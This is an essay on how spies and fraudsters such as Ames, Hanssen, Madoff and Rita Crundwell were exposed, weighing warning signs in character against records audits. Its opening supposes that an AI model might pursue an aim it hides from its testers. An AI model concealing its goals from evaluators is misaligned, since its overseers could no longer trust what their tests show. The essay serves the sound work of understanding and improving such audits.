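# How long-running spies and Ponzi schemers were exposed: character, records, informants and the lessons for auditing AI

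## The question, the three main cases and the terms

Some people commit a serious crime for years inside an institution that trusts them, and hide it from colleagues, and often from their families, behind an ordinary working life. Such a person leads a double life and, in security work, is also called an insider, meaning someone who misuses access that an institution has given them. Examples include an intelligence officer who sells the names of his agency's sources and a money manager who never invests his clients' deposits. The damage can be enormous, and after each arrest people ask what gave the person away and whether somebody could have seen it sooner. People who audit artificial intelligence now face a similar question, since an AI model might pursue an aim that it does not disclose to its testers.

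The answers differ even for cases that investigators have examined closely. When Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, died in January 2026, Free Malaysia Today's *Ex-CIA agent convicted of spying for Soviets dies in prison* (2026) attributed the suspicion against him to his and his wife's luxurious lifestyle. Campbell (2026), in *Notorious CIA spy whose treachery caused the deaths of countless sources*, credited a joint team investigating the loss of American sources, and then FBI surveillance. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994) supports both versions. The committee concluded that sudden affluence had made Ames the focus of investigators, and noted that his large purchases had apparently raised no questions at the CIA.

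The people around these men were professionals. Sandra Grimes, one of the CIA officers who identified Ames, had known him as a co-worker for more than twenty years and had once carpooled with him, according to AFCEA's *Tracking Down a CIA Mole*. Robert Hanssen worked in the part of the FBI that looked for Soviet spies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, examined Bernard Madoff's firm but failed to uncover his fraud. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that bribery or any other improper connection with Madoff or his family had influenced the examiners.

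### The three men

Aldrich Ames worked for the CIA for 31 years, mostly in the directorate that runs clandestine operations. In April 1985, while he headed the branch that checked Soviet operations for signs of betrayal, he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered information to the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, for $50,000. He spied until the FBI arrested him on 21 February 1994. By then Moscow had paid him about $2.5 million, and by the Senate committee's count ten of the sources the CIA lost had been executed. He pleaded guilty, received a life sentence and died in a Maryland prison at 84, according to NPR's *CIA turncoat Aldrich Ames, who sold U.S. secrets to the Soviets, dies* (2026).

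Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spent most of his career in counterintelligence, the work of detecting and thwarting foreign spies. He sold secrets to Soviet and later Russian intelligence in three periods: 1979 to 1981, 1985 to 1991 and 1999 to 2001. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) states that he betrayed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed. In late 2000 the FBI received information identifying him, and it arrested him on 18 February 2001. He too pleaded guilty and was sentenced to life in prison, where he died in 2023.

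Bernard Madoff founded a securities firm in 1960, served as chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange and became one of the most respected men in American finance. He also ran a fraudulent investment service alongside the firm's legitimate business, and it collapsed in December 2008. His clients believed they had about $65 billion with him. They had actually given him about $20 billion, according to WRAL's *Five things you didn't know about Bernie Madoff's epic scam*, though other counts of the loss are a few billion lower. He pleaded guilty in March 2009, was sentenced to 150 years and died at 82.

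Nobody has settled when Madoff's fraud began. In a deposition from prison, Madoff maintained that it started in 1992. Financial Advisor's *Madoff Clients Fighting For Fortunes Get Help From The Con Man* describes some 80 lawsuits in which the trustee winding up the firm sought to recover about $100 million in profits from customers who had invested before that year. A late start date would help them keep the money. FBI agents who questioned Madoff at his apartment noted that he dated the fraud to the 1960s, though he later denied telling them this. Frank DiPascali, a senior employee who pleaded guilty, also gave inconsistent dates. His plea pointed to the 1980s, according to ABA Journal's *$65B Madoff Ponzi Scheme May Have Begun As Early as 1984*, but at the trial of his former colleagues he traced the fake trades back to the 1970s. So the fraud lasted at least sixteen years and possibly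 more than forty.

### Dead drops, mole hunts and other terms

A spy has to hand over documents and collect money, and meeting a foreign intelligence officer to do so is risky. A dead drop is a hiding place where one party leaves a package for the other to fetch later, so the two don't have to meet. Ames used several around Washington after he came back from a posting in Rome in 1989. In one attempt in August 1992, according to the Senate committee, he made a pencil mark at an agreed spot in the morning and left his package at a different spot at four in the afternoon. The next day he checked whether the Russians had rubbed out the mark to show that they had the package. The mark was still there, so he took the package back and tried again in September. The method was slow, and the small hiding places limited both the documents he could pass and the cash he could receive.

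A mole hunt is a search inside an intelligence service for an employee who is working for the other side. It tends to begin when sources fall silent or are reported arrested, and the service has to decide whether to blame bad luck, careless handling, intercepted communications or one of its own people. If suspicion settles on an employee, investigators list everyone who had access to the operations that failed, and then try to shorten the list. This is harder when there is more than one traitor, because investigators can blame one spy for losses that another caused. Ames and Hanssen betrayed the same two KGB officers in 1985, and that year investigators could also attribute some of the losses to Edward Lee Howard, a dismissed CIA employee.

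Two routine checks on employees recur in the spy cases. The polygraph, or lie detector, records bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers deception from those reactions. A former examiner told the CIA's inspector general that someone who does not fear detection will not necessarily react as the test requires. A background reinvestigation, which the CIA conducts every five years, repeats the vetting an employee went through on joining. Investigators interview people who know the employee and look at financial and other records. Because a reinvestigation gathers both opinions and documents, when somebody claims that one caught or missed a spy, it helps to ask whether the opinions or the documents did so.

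Madoff's crime was a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money and reports profits that were never made. In an invented example, ten clients deposit $100,000 each. The manager invests nothing and, after a year, sends out statements showing a 10 percent gain. The clients now have $1.1 million on paper, but the account holds $1 million. One client withdraws her $110,000 and tells her friends how well she did, which leaves $890,000 in the account against $990,000 on paper. After a second year with a reported gain of 10 percent, the paper total is $1,089,000. The shortfall has grown from $100,000 to $199,000, even though the manager has spent nothing on himself. New deposits bring in cash but add an equal debt. The scheme fails when clients ask to withdraw more than the cash on hand. Spying has no similar mechanism that eventually forces exposure, and Hanssen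 was two months from mandatory retirement when the FBI arrested him.

### Four stages of exposure

"What exposed him?" sounds like one question, but it runs together at least four:

1. First suspicion: what made anyone think that something was wrong, with or without a name attached?
2. Singling out: what picked this person from all those who could have done it?
3. Proof: what ruled out the innocent explanations?
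4. Ending: what actually stopped the wrongdoing?

Different kinds of evidence can raise the first suspicion, identify the culprit and prove the fraud. Suppose that a buyer in a hospital's purchasing office sets up a company in her sister's name and has the hospital pay it for surgical gloves that never arrive. After three years, a ward nurse complains that the cupboards are empty although the hospital is spending twice as much on gloves as before. This loss raises the first suspicion. Eight people could have approved the orders, but the buyer's conduct singles her out, because a clerk remembers that she never takes a holiday and lets nobody else deal with that supplier. The supplier's bank records, disclosed under a court order, prove the fraud by showing that the money flowed on to her own account. By then the fraud has already ended for an unrelated reason. The hospital merged with a larger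 one, whose managers cancelled all the small contracts.

The same fraud could be exposed in a different order. In this version, a computer check of invoices finds that the supplier's invoice numbers are consecutive, as they would be if the hospital were its only customer, so a record raises the first suspicion. A former partner of the buyer then telephones the auditors with her name. That call is a tip, meaning information volunteered by a colleague, relative, victim, defector or paid source. The buyer confesses, which supplies the proof, and the hospital ends the fraud by dismissing her. Although the crime is the same in both versions, the answer to whether behaviour or bookkeeping exposed her is different, and even within one version it depends on the stage.

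Much of the disagreement about Ames is of this sort. The CIA's short history of the search, posted in 2009, includes vanished sources, a friend's remark about his money, a match between bank deposits and meetings, and notes that the FBI took from his household rubbish. An obituary that covers the search in one sentence will mention only one of these. The stages can also happen together. When a Ponzi scheme runs out of cash, its clients may learn within a day that there was a fraud, who ran it and that it is over.

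### Changes in character, old faults and records

"Behaviour" is also too broad a term, because it covers both shifts in character and standing faults. A shift in character is a change in someone's general conduct after the wrongdoing began, as when a punctual man starts to come in late or a sociable one stops going to lunch. A standing fault is one the person already had. Either may serve as a warning sign, which is a visible trait, habit or event that is said to raise the chance that a person is a concealed wrongdoer. If a secret crime affects the rest of a person's life, we should expect to find shifts. A standing fault cannot be an effect of the crime, because it came first, but it might mark out people who are more likely to commit one, or it might also be common among their innocent colleagues.

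In Ames's case, for example, the Senate committee put "drunkenness" first among the problems that should have made his supervisors reconsider his employment, and press accounts repeat the word. But his CIA security file already held a report of a drunken Christmas party in 1973, more than eleven years before he approached the KGB on 16 April 1985. Showing that he drank more heavily once he was spying would require evidence from before and after that date. For Madoff, however, the possible start dates of the fraud lie some thirty years apart, so nobody can properly test a claim that his character changed after he began to steal.

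A money trail belongs in neither category. Deposits, transfers, trades and system access leave records, and a records audit checks them without relying on a judgement of the person's character. The audit does rely on the records being genuine. A fraudster can print his own account statements, so a careful auditor wants third-party confirmation, meaning the same record from someone other than the person under examination.

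Unexplained wealth is hard to classify. Colleagues see the spending as behaviour, like drinking or boasting, but they can't see whether lawful income explains it. In 1988 a CIA employee reported that an officer in the Soviet division was spending much more than a government salary would allow. The agency's investigator confirmed this, but the officer then showed that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. The inquiry had lasted a year and had tied up the only investigator assigned to the lost Soviet sources. To colleagues, that officer and Ames would have looked much alike, and it took documents to tell an inheritance from KGB payments. It seems fairest to divide the credit by counting the spending as a warning sign, a colleague's report of it as a tip, and the finding that no lawful income covers it as the result of a records audit.

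There are three competing answers to the original question. The most intuitive is that character and conduct exposed the spies and schemers, or would have if someone had put together what their colleagues already saw. Sceptics hold that people are poor judges of their colleagues and that only an audit of records exposes a concealed wrongdoer. Others credit neither colleagues nor auditors, and think most double lives end because an informant supplies a name or the money runs out.

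## The view that warning signs in character and conduct were visible

Most of the people who think that colleagues could have spotted these offenders are practitioners: psychologists who have worked on spy cases, researchers on personnel security, and officials who run programmes to find insiders early. They say that a traitor is usually a troubled employee, that the trouble starts before the crime, and that colleagues see much of it. On this view, the institution is to blame in a case like Ames's, because it had the warning signs and never connected them. The US Army's insider threat hub works on this principle. According to West Point (2021), it exists to detect "concerning behaviors" among Army personnel, and uses machine learning among other tools to find patterns in them.

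The research behind such offices goes back several decades. In the late 1990s Jerrold Post, a former CIA psychiatrist, completed a two-year study for the Department of Defense with two colleagues, Eric Shaw and Keven Ruby. Drawing on interviews, case studies and earlier literature, they identified a cluster of psychological characteristics that the offenders shared, according to *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider*. Shaw later developed the critical-path model, first published in 2005. His firm, IRG, calls it the leading framework among psychologists and security professionals who deal with insiders. IRG sells training in the model, which is a reason to discount its praise a little, but more than 500 professionals have taken the training.

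### The critical path

Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers give the standard account of the model in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015). They began with individual cases and asked what weaknesses each offender brought to the job, what stress made those weaknesses worse, and what supervisors and co-workers should have been able to see. They also asked what stopped managers from intervening successfully and why some interventions backfired. The answers became the stages of a path along which a troubled employee becomes dangerous.

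The path starts with personal predispositions, which include medical and psychiatric conditions that impair judgement, such as alcoholism; difficulty getting along with others; a history of breaking rules; ties to people with hostile or criminal interests; and unusual travel. Shaw and Sellers write, "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." They cite a 2010 study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 of whom had difficulties with alcohol. John Walker, who sold Navy codes to Moscow, had burgled a petrol station as a young man, and a judge gave him the choice of jail or enlistment. Hanssen came from a family with two generations of police corruption, which he said "really lowered the bar" for him.

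Many harmless people have such histories, so the model also includes stressors, which are events, welcome or unwelcome, that force a person to adjust, such as a bereavement, a debt, a new post or a bad performance review. Shaw and Sellers cite an unpublished analysis by Rhiannon Weaver, in which 78 percent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they first contacted a foreign government, and 92 percent had one before they handed over any secrets. They give the example of Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the Army whose mother died suddenly. About a year later, doctors found that his wife had cancer. She lived for roughly three more years, and he told an interviewer that he did most of his spying during that time.

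Under stress, the vulnerable employee begins to do things that others notice, which the model calls concerning behaviours. They range from lateness and quarrels to breaches of security rules, unreported foreign travel and financial misconduct. Jonathan Pollard, a Navy analyst who spied for Israel, threatened to sue his supervisor and told lies about kidnapping and torture. Chelsea Manning, the soldier who gave WikiLeaks a huge store of classified files, had earlier posted a video of the inside of a secure facility on YouTube. Shaw and Sellers also report that 80 percent of offenders in one study had come to their employers' attention through such conduct. Those offenders had attacked their organisations' computer systems, though people often repeat the figure as if it described spies.

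The organisation then responds badly. It may do nothing, because privacy rules and office boundaries keep any one manager from seeing the whole record, or because co-workers fear wrecking somebody's career. It may also overreact. One company dismissed its chief information officer for monitoring executives' communications, and several years later he hacked into its systems. He blamed the rude and humiliating treatment he had received from security staff. The path ends with the hostile act, which usually takes some preparation that others may observe. In a study of insider attacks on financial firms' computers, somebody else, most often a co-worker, had specific knowledge of the insider's plans or activities in 31 percent of cases.

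Shaw and Sellers claim that risk grows as these factors accumulate, and that the factors tend to appear in roughly the order of the path. They also claim that very few employees ever show all of them and that good management can take a person off the path. They suggest that investigators might give points for each factor and compare an employee's total with those of known offenders. But they are more cautious than many who cite them. They say that the science of determining security risks is in its infancy and that its ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established". They also deny that past failures usually came from simply ignoring visible clues.

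The model's claim about the order of events rests on Weaver's unpublished analysis, and Shaw and Sellers later offer that order as a hypothesis for researchers to test. The boundary between the stages is also loose, because any predisposition that shows itself during employment counts as a concerning behaviour too. A man who drank heavily before he joined and still does would therefore seem to advance along the path without having changed. This makes it harder to distinguish long-standing faults from changes in character. Of the 24 spies in the alcohol study, 11 were heavy drinkers, but only nine reported drinking more once they were spying.

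### What imprisoned spies told their interviewers

In the 1980s, the American intelligence agencies tried a more direct method, Project Slammer, in which government researchers interviewed convicted spies and assessed them psychologically. They also asked people who had known the spies how the men had seemed to them while the spying went on. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project Slammer Interim Report* (1990) gives no count of the interviews, but records that all the subjects so far were men and that most had volunteered to spy.

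The men's accounts of themselves are oddly ordinary. When he began spying, the typical subject believed that he was special and deserved better, that his situation was unsatisfactory, and that he had no easier way out. He thought he was only doing what others often did. He did not see himself as a bad person or a traitor, and he believed his spying was separate from his government work and did not cancel its merit. He thought security rules did not really apply to him. Because he found them easy to evade, he concluded that the information couldn't be very important, or somebody would have protected it better.

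Part of this supports the view that signs were visible. The men said they could easily explain new wealth or foreign travel with a false story, that people rarely challenged the story, and that those who did ask accepted the answer. They often told someone close to them what they were doing. Almost all of them first thought of spying after gaining a position of trust. The researchers concluded that screening new employees still mattered, but that continuing to check existing ones seemed increasingly worthwhile.

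But the interviews also describe people who coped. The first contact with a foreign intelligence officer made them anxious, but after that the business became "much more bearable". Some grew weary of it years later and thought of confessing, though they hoped to avoid punishment. The theory depends on spies showing some strain, and a man who believes he is doing nothing very terrible has less reason to fall apart at work. The interviews are also less reliable because the men were explaining themselves from prison and had some interest in describing their crimes as the natural result of narrowing options.

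A later Slammer report dealt with clues that co-workers and supervisors could have noticed. According to *Turning a Blind Eye to Spies* (1994), in Harper's, a former counterintelligence official leaked it in the year of Ames's arrest because he felt that the CIA and other agencies were ignoring its lessons. Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant in Berlin who spied for East Germany, said that before he started, he had told his supervisors that he did not want his job and that they should take away his clearance. They sent him to a psychiatrist but let him keep his clearance. Once he was spying, he carried secret documents into an unsecured room across the hall and began to photograph them. Two sets of colleagues walked in on him, apologised for the interruption and left.

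### Debts, affairs and other recorded troubles

Testimony like Carney's can't show how common such signs are. The best source for that is a database kept by the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Department of Defense set up in 1986 after John Walker's spy ring was exposed. Its researchers collect press reports, biographies and other open sources on Americans who spied or tried to, and code each case for dozens of personal details. The first report, *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992), covered 117 people and noted that many had broken the government's minimum standards for holding a clearance.

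A decade later, the sample had grown to 150 spies in Herbig and Wiskoff's (2002) *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*. They found that 80 percent had shown at least one problem under the 13 guidelines that officials use to grant or withdraw clearances, which is probably the strongest single figure in favour of the view. They also found that 41 of the 150 (27 percent) had gone through a personal crisis in the months before they turned to espionage. The most recent count, Herbig's (2017) *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, covers 209 people and adds details about money and changes in behaviour.

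| Recorded sign | Number and share | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign attachments, such as relatives abroad | 66 (44%) | 150 |
| Debts that made the person willing to sell secrets | 58 (39%) | 150 |
| Immoderate drinking | 40 (27%) | 150 |
| Illegal drug use | 40 (27%) | 150 |
| Personal crisis in the months before spying | 41 (27%) | 150 |
| Trouble with debt before spying | 68 (33%) | 209 |
| Unexplained affluence while spying | 44 (21%) | 209 |
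| Marital problems before spying | 20 (10%) | 209 |
| Radically different behaviour, before or during spying | 29 (14%) | 209 |

Most of these shares are probably too low, so an advocate of warning signs can fairly treat them as minimums. When the sources did not mention a problem, Herbig and Wiskoff counted the answer as "no or unknown", but a journalist writing a short article about an obscure sailor had no reason to mention his gambling. Herbig likewise calculates her percentages from all 209 people, although much of the information about them is missing.

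Nobody knows the corresponding figures for employees who never spied. Herbig and Wiskoff could not determine whether the spies' problems were more frequent or serious than those of other people with clearances. The 80 percent figure also depends on a broad definition of a problem. The guidelines cover foreign influence, so a spy with close relatives abroad could be counted without any fault of character. The list of crises is even broader, since it includes a new engagement and a house move. Herbig and Wiskoff note that most people face some unexpected upset in any eight-month period, and suspect that many of the other 109 spies did too.

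The last row of the table is most relevant to the popular belief that a guilty secret changes people. In Herbig's sample, seven people behaved radically differently only before they began to spy, nine both before and during, and 13 only during. So the records show such a change during the spying for 22 of the 209 people, about one in ten. Even if the true number were three times as high, most of these spies would have seemed much the same to their colleagues. Money trouble and unexplained money turn up far more often than changed behaviour.

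### Why colleagues who notice do not report

Reports from co-workers do sometimes expose a spy. Michael Allen, a retired sailor, was working as a civilian clerk at a naval air station in the Philippines in 1986 when his colleagues began to share what they had noticed about him. He photocopied too much, boasted of dealings with foreign agents, carried false police credentials and spent freely. They told the Naval Investigative Service, whose agents filmed him stuffing classified papers into his clothes. Allen is the kind of offender the critical-path model describes, and the model's supporters would like everybody to report such behaviour as his colleagues did.

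People who notice warning signs usually don't report them. Carney's visitors closed the door again, and Arthur Walker, a member of his brother John's ring, said from prison that "a lot of people just tend to mind their own business". Herbig and Wiskoff describe an Army warrant officer, James Hall, who lived lavishly on Soviet and East German money and told conflicting stories about where it came from. The Army twice renewed his clearance while he was spying. Under a presidential order, employees with clearances are expected to report anything that raises doubts about a colleague's access, but Herbig describes the rate of reporting as extremely low.

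PERSEREC commissioned several pieces of research to find out why. In a 1994 national poll that Herbig summarises, the public split evenly on whether someone who sees a co-worker break security rules should report him at once or first tell him to stop. Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies followed this up in 2003 with focus groups on reporting by supervisors and co-workers, and found the same reluctance. People dislike turning in someone they work with, especially when he may lose his clearance, and with it his job. Agencies have tried to make the choice easier by offering troubled employees confidential help, but many employees doubt that a government programme will keep their problems private.

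Participants in the 2003 focus groups said they would overcome their reluctance to report a colleague if the behaviour was clearly serious and connected with security. In 2005, Wood, Kent Crawford and Eric Lang therefore reviewed the official lists of reportable behaviour and used further focus groups to reduce them to a core list. It includes learning that a colleague is in contact with someone from a foreign intelligence service or keeps classified papers at home. Participants said they understood why such behaviour mattered and would report it.

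A promise made in a focus group is weak evidence of what people do in an office, as Carney's colleagues showed. Even taken at face value, the result is a problem for the critical-path model, because the behaviour people are willing to report comes late on the path, close to the crime. They are reluctant to report drinking, absence and a failing marriage, the early signs that would let a manager intervene before any secrets are lost. An agency that adopts the short list may get more reports, but it loses much of the early warning that made the theory attractive.

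### A model built from people who were caught

The main objection to this approach is that Shaw and other researchers started with offenders and looked backwards for what they had in common. This can show that many spies drank or owed money, but not that drinkers and debtors are more likely than their colleagues to spy. About one American in ten has a personality disorder, for instance, and hardly any of them will ever betray an employer. A 1988 Air Force study looked at 23 of the service's own personnel who had spied or tried to, searching for common features that could identify others. According to Wood and Wiskoff, it concluded that no absolute characteristics existed from which to build a profile.

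Hindsight also distorts the offenders' histories. After an arrest, investigators and journalists interview people and read files about the offender far more thoroughly than anyone would for an innocent colleague. Odd remarks and missed meetings then stand out because people know about the crime.

These studies also leave out offenders whom nobody has caught. If chaotic people are easier to catch, a study of prisoners will make spies look more chaotic than they are. The PERSEREC data offer some support for this. Authorities intercepted about a quarter of the 150 spies before they passed any information. Herbig and Wiskoff found that those who succeeded were older, better educated and more often married than those who failed. Spies who are never caught may be more settled still, although nobody has measured them.

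The model's developers have accepted much of this. They acknowledge that the model is based only on cases that were detected and investigated, and they compare the resulting bias to that of studying a disease only in hospital patients. They also admit that an approach built to notice unusual people may miss an offender who shows few warning signs. But they point out that research outside the spy cases supports parts of the model, such as studies linking substance abuse and family background with crime in general. They argue that investigators should use the model to organise an inquiry, not to decide it, and should always check its results against other information. Shaw and Sellers had already recommended it mainly for assessing employees who have come to attention for some other reason. This is much easier than finding one spy among thousands of ordinary staff, where even a good test would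 flag many innocent people.

The model's developers have also begun to make the missing comparison. In a pilot study they described in 2022, they scored three groups on the model's factors. Employees known to be in good standing averaged 14.8 points, people referred for investigation 27.0, and known offenders from past cases 51.7. The gap between the last two groups is the most encouraging result, because investigators need to tell real offenders from people who merely look suspicious.

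The developers called these results preliminary. They reported only averages, without the size of the groups or the spread of scores, so the groups may have overlapped a good deal despite the difference in averages. The offenders' scores also came from archived cases, and a file compiled for a prosecution is likely to contain more drinking, debt and quarrels than the file of an employee nobody has had reason to investigate. Some of the difference in scores may therefore reflect how thoroughly each group had been investigated. A fairer test would score a large group of employees now, set the scores aside, and check years later which of them had done harm. The developers agree that the model needs such studies. Since so few employees become spies, a study would have to be very large or very long, and would probably have to count lesser offences as well.

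The case of Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba, shows how much the interpretation of a warning sign can depend on knowing the outcome. In 2015 Shaw and Sellers used her to illustrate concerning behaviour, because she had reportedly walked out of an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis and had alienated colleagues in her field. By 2022 the model's developers were citing her as an example of the opposite kind of offender, one who stays composed and avoids attention. Both descriptions may be accurate. Plenty of analysts are difficult colleagues, and leaving a meeting early became evidence only once people knew she worked for Cuba.

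## The view that only records expose a concealed wrongdoer

If Montes's manner looked suspicious only to people who already knew she was a spy, an institution might do better to ignore manner and check documents such as bank statements, invoices and access logs, as sceptics about warning signs argue.

People who hold this view argue that someone who steals or spies for years has to keep going back to the money or the files, and usually profits from it. Both the access and the profit leave traces, such as a log entry, a transfer between accounts or a house bought without a mortgage. Drinking and absence are traces too, but an offender has much more control over what her colleagues think of her than over a record that somebody else holds. An embezzler can be punctual and generous at the office, but she can't alter the bank's copy of her statements. So the checker should go to the record, preferably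 a copy the suspect has never handled.

An employer can also run the same record check on every employee without accusing anyone, so it matters less that colleagues dislike reporting each other.

The premise about payment fails for a spy who works out of conviction. Montes took no salary from Cuba, only some money for expenses, so an auditor who compared her spending with her pay would have found no discrepancy. She needed access to secrets, but reading secret reports on Cuba was her job. She memorised what she read and typed it up at home, so she didn't need to copy documents or carry them out. An access log can't show that an employee memorised a file she was entitled to open. With a spy like that, an investigator probably needs some other lead before the records are much use.

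### What each kind of audit compares

An audit compares two things that ought to agree. In the simplest check on a person, these are spending and known income. Suppose a customs officer takes home $52,000 in a year. Over that year his net worth rises from $90,000 to $180,000, and he spends $45,000 on rent, food and holidays. He must have received about $135,000, of which $83,000 has no known source. He may have a good explanation, such as the inheritance that accounted for a CIA employee's heavy spending in 1988. The method misses a thief who hides his money and lives modestly.

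Employees list their accounts, debts, property and often a spouse's income on a financial disclosure form. A thief will leave things out, so the form is useful mainly when somebody compares it with tax returns, land registers and bank data. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, so a person with $45,000 to hide may make five deposits of $9,000. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is itself a crime, and an analyst can search for a run of deposits just under the limit. But these reports cover only cash, so they miss a thief who uses cheques.

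Access logs record who opened which file and when, but someone has to compare them with the work the employee was supposed to be doing. Hanssen searched FBI computer files for signs that anyone suspected him, and nobody was checking those searches.

Third-party confirmation fails if the client can get between the auditor and the bank or supplier that holds the record. Auditors of the Italian company Parmalat, which collapsed in 2003 with a fictional $9 billion in its accounts, sent confirmation requests to an address that Parmalat had given them and that belonged to one of its lawyers (Fortune, 2020). At Wirecard, a German payments company, auditors from Ernst & Young (EY) relied on screenshots and documents from Wirecard itself and from a trustee as evidence of money in a Singapore bank. The SEC's examiners also failed to verify Madoff's trades. The problem may well persist. A former EY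 partner claims in a lawsuit that the firm has not closed the gaps that a cluster of scandals exposed in 2020, according to Bloomberg Government's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* (2025).

Compulsory leave works differently because it removes the person who keeps the records consistent. A clerk who steals one customer's payment may cover the gap with the next customer's, so she has to be at her desk when that payment arrives. If her employer sends her away for two weeks and gives her job to somebody else, the gap may appear, or a customer may call with a question she would have intercepted. The substitute has to do the whole job without taking instructions from her.

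### How a stand-in found Rita Crundwell's account

Rita Crundwell, the comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 16,000 people, stole $53.7 million from it over about two decades. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*, she joined the city's finance department in 1970, while still at school, and became comptroller and treasurer in 1983. On 18 December 1990 she opened a bank account in the city's name that she alone controlled. She labelled it RSCDA, for Reserve Sewer Capital Development Account, though the city had no such account. She moved about $181,000 into it in 1991 and $5.8 million in 2008, and spent the money on houses, vehicles, jewellery and show horses.

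On 8 September 2009, for example, she wrote cheques for $150,000 and $200,000 on two of the city's accounts and paid both into a third, its Capital Development Fund. Later that day she wrote a $350,000 cheque on the fund, payable to "Treasurer", and deposited it in the secret account. To explain the payment, she made up an invoice from the State of Illinois for a sewer project. She then moved $225,000 from the secret account to her horse business, just in time to cover a cheque for a horse called Pizzazzy Lady.

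Crundwell collected the city's mail herself so nobody else would see the statements for the secret account. When she was away, a relative or another employee picked it up and put hers aside. At budget meetings she blamed the city's lack of money on the economy and late payments from the state.

In 2011 Crundwell took four weeks of paid holiday and twelve unpaid. While she was away, a city clerk, Kathe Swanson, did her job. According to *Fraud in Dixon Illinois*, a university teaching case (Sawayda, 2015), Crundwell normally told Swanson which accounts to ask the bank about. This time Swanson was in a hurry and asked for all of them. She had never heard of one of the accounts, and its money had been spent on things like horses and jewellery. She took the statements to the mayor, Jim Burke, who went to the FBI. Crundwell kept stealing for about five months while agents built their case, and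 they arrested her on 17 April 2012. Prosecutors at first accused her of taking $30 million in six years (Associated Press, 2012), but her guilty plea covered thefts back to 1990. She was sentenced to 19 years and 7 months in prison.

The case only partly supports compulsory leave. Crundwell chose to take the time off, and her earlier absences had not exposed her because the people who collected the mail followed her instructions. Swanson had previously worked from Crundwell's list of accounts, but this time she got the list from the bank.

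People in Dixon noticed that Crundwell lived beyond her $80,000 salary. They assumed that she made her money from horses (Shaw Local, 2012), and some thought she had an inheritance. The horses were a reasonable explanation, since she had won 52 championships. Burke says that he became suspicious and asked the city's accounting firm about her, but the firm rebuffed him. He had his own oversight to defend by then, so he may remember events in his own favor. If he is right, a warning sign reached people who could have checked the records but didn't.

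### Why the yearly audits missed it

After the arrest, Burke complained that "the annual audit didn't show anything" and that the auditors had even approved of the city's cash controls, according to ABA Journal's *Longtime Comptroller Is Accused of Stealing $30M From Small Illinois Town*. One reason the auditors missed the theft is that they relied on documents Crundwell had produced. She made 159 false invoices, and Devon Bruce, the lawyer who sued the auditors for the city, found obvious faults in them. Some lacked the state's logo or a contact number, and one was dated 31 November 2004. Bruce argued that a call to the state's transport department would have shown that the invoices were false. The auditors could also have looked for the projects in the council's minutes, or visited the sites to check whether they had been built.

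The accounting firm, Clifton Gunderson, replied that its audits did not require the extra tests that might detect fraud. Sawayda points out that auditors also examine only a sample of documents. Sampling could explain one clean audit more easily than twenty. Crundwell's false invoices averaged about eight a year. If, to use invented figures, the city handled 3,000 invoices annually and an auditor drew 50 at random, the chance of drawing at least one false invoice would be about one in eight. Over twenty such audits, it would rise to about 93 percent. Bad luck in sampling therefore seems an unlikely explanation for two decades of clean audits, although an auditor who drew a false invoice might still have accepted it.

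The firm was also poorly placed to doubt Crundwell. It did the city's monthly bookkeeping and some of its payroll work (CPA Practice Advisor, 2013), so it was partly checking its own work. Its staff also prepared her tax returns, according to the lawsuit described in the Daily Herald's *Dixon sues audit firm for failing to detect fraud*. She had friends at the firm and had played on its softball team in the 1980s.

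In 2005 new rules barred a firm from auditing a client for which it did such work. Clifton Gunderson gave up the audit, and Samuel Card, an accountant in a nearby town, took it over. The city alleged that the firm kept doing the audit and just had Card sign it. The firm said it had only compiled basic figures to help him. State regulators later refused to renew Card's licence for at least ten years because he had relied inappropriately on the city and Clifton Gunderson, according to findings reproduced by Edgar County Watchdogs (2015).

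The city's bank held a complete and genuine record throughout. But it had let Crundwell open the account alone, without the resolution its own rules required, and it accepted large cheques made out to "Treasurer". The accountants and the bank eventually paid Dixon $40 million, including $35.15 million from Clifton Gunderson's successor, according to The Bond Buyer's *Illinois City Settles Lawsuit Over Thieving Ex-Comptroller*. The settlement doesn't establish fault, but firms rarely pay that much to settle a weak claim.

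### An audit experiment on Indonesian village roads

Dixon is a single case, and it was discovered. Measuring what audits achieve in general also requires measuring the theft that auditors miss. The economist Olken did this in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), using 608 villages on Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with public money. Before the work started, officials in a randomly chosen group of villages learned that government auditors would definitely examine their project and read out the results at a village meeting. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4 percent.

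When the roads were finished, Olken's engineers dug ten small holes in each one to measure the sand, rock and gravel. His team also collected local prices and asked villagers what the workers had earned. He then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Since even an honest builder loses some material, he had four short test roads built to measure the loss.

About 28 percent of the reported spending on roads was missing in villages that were not promised an audit, compared with 19 percent in villages that were. The difference for roads alone was only marginally significant (p = 0.058), but it was clearer when Olken included culverts and retaining walls. The threat of an audit seems to have been what reduced the missing spending, since villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those visited only afterwards.

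This is good evidence that audits deter theft, but weaker evidence that they expose thieves. Nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared when officials knew that auditors were coming. The auditors found something wrong in 90 percent of the villages, but mostly procedural faults, such as missing receipts or unwritten tenders. These faults tended to occur where more money was missing, but the auditors rarely found anything that could have convicted anybody.

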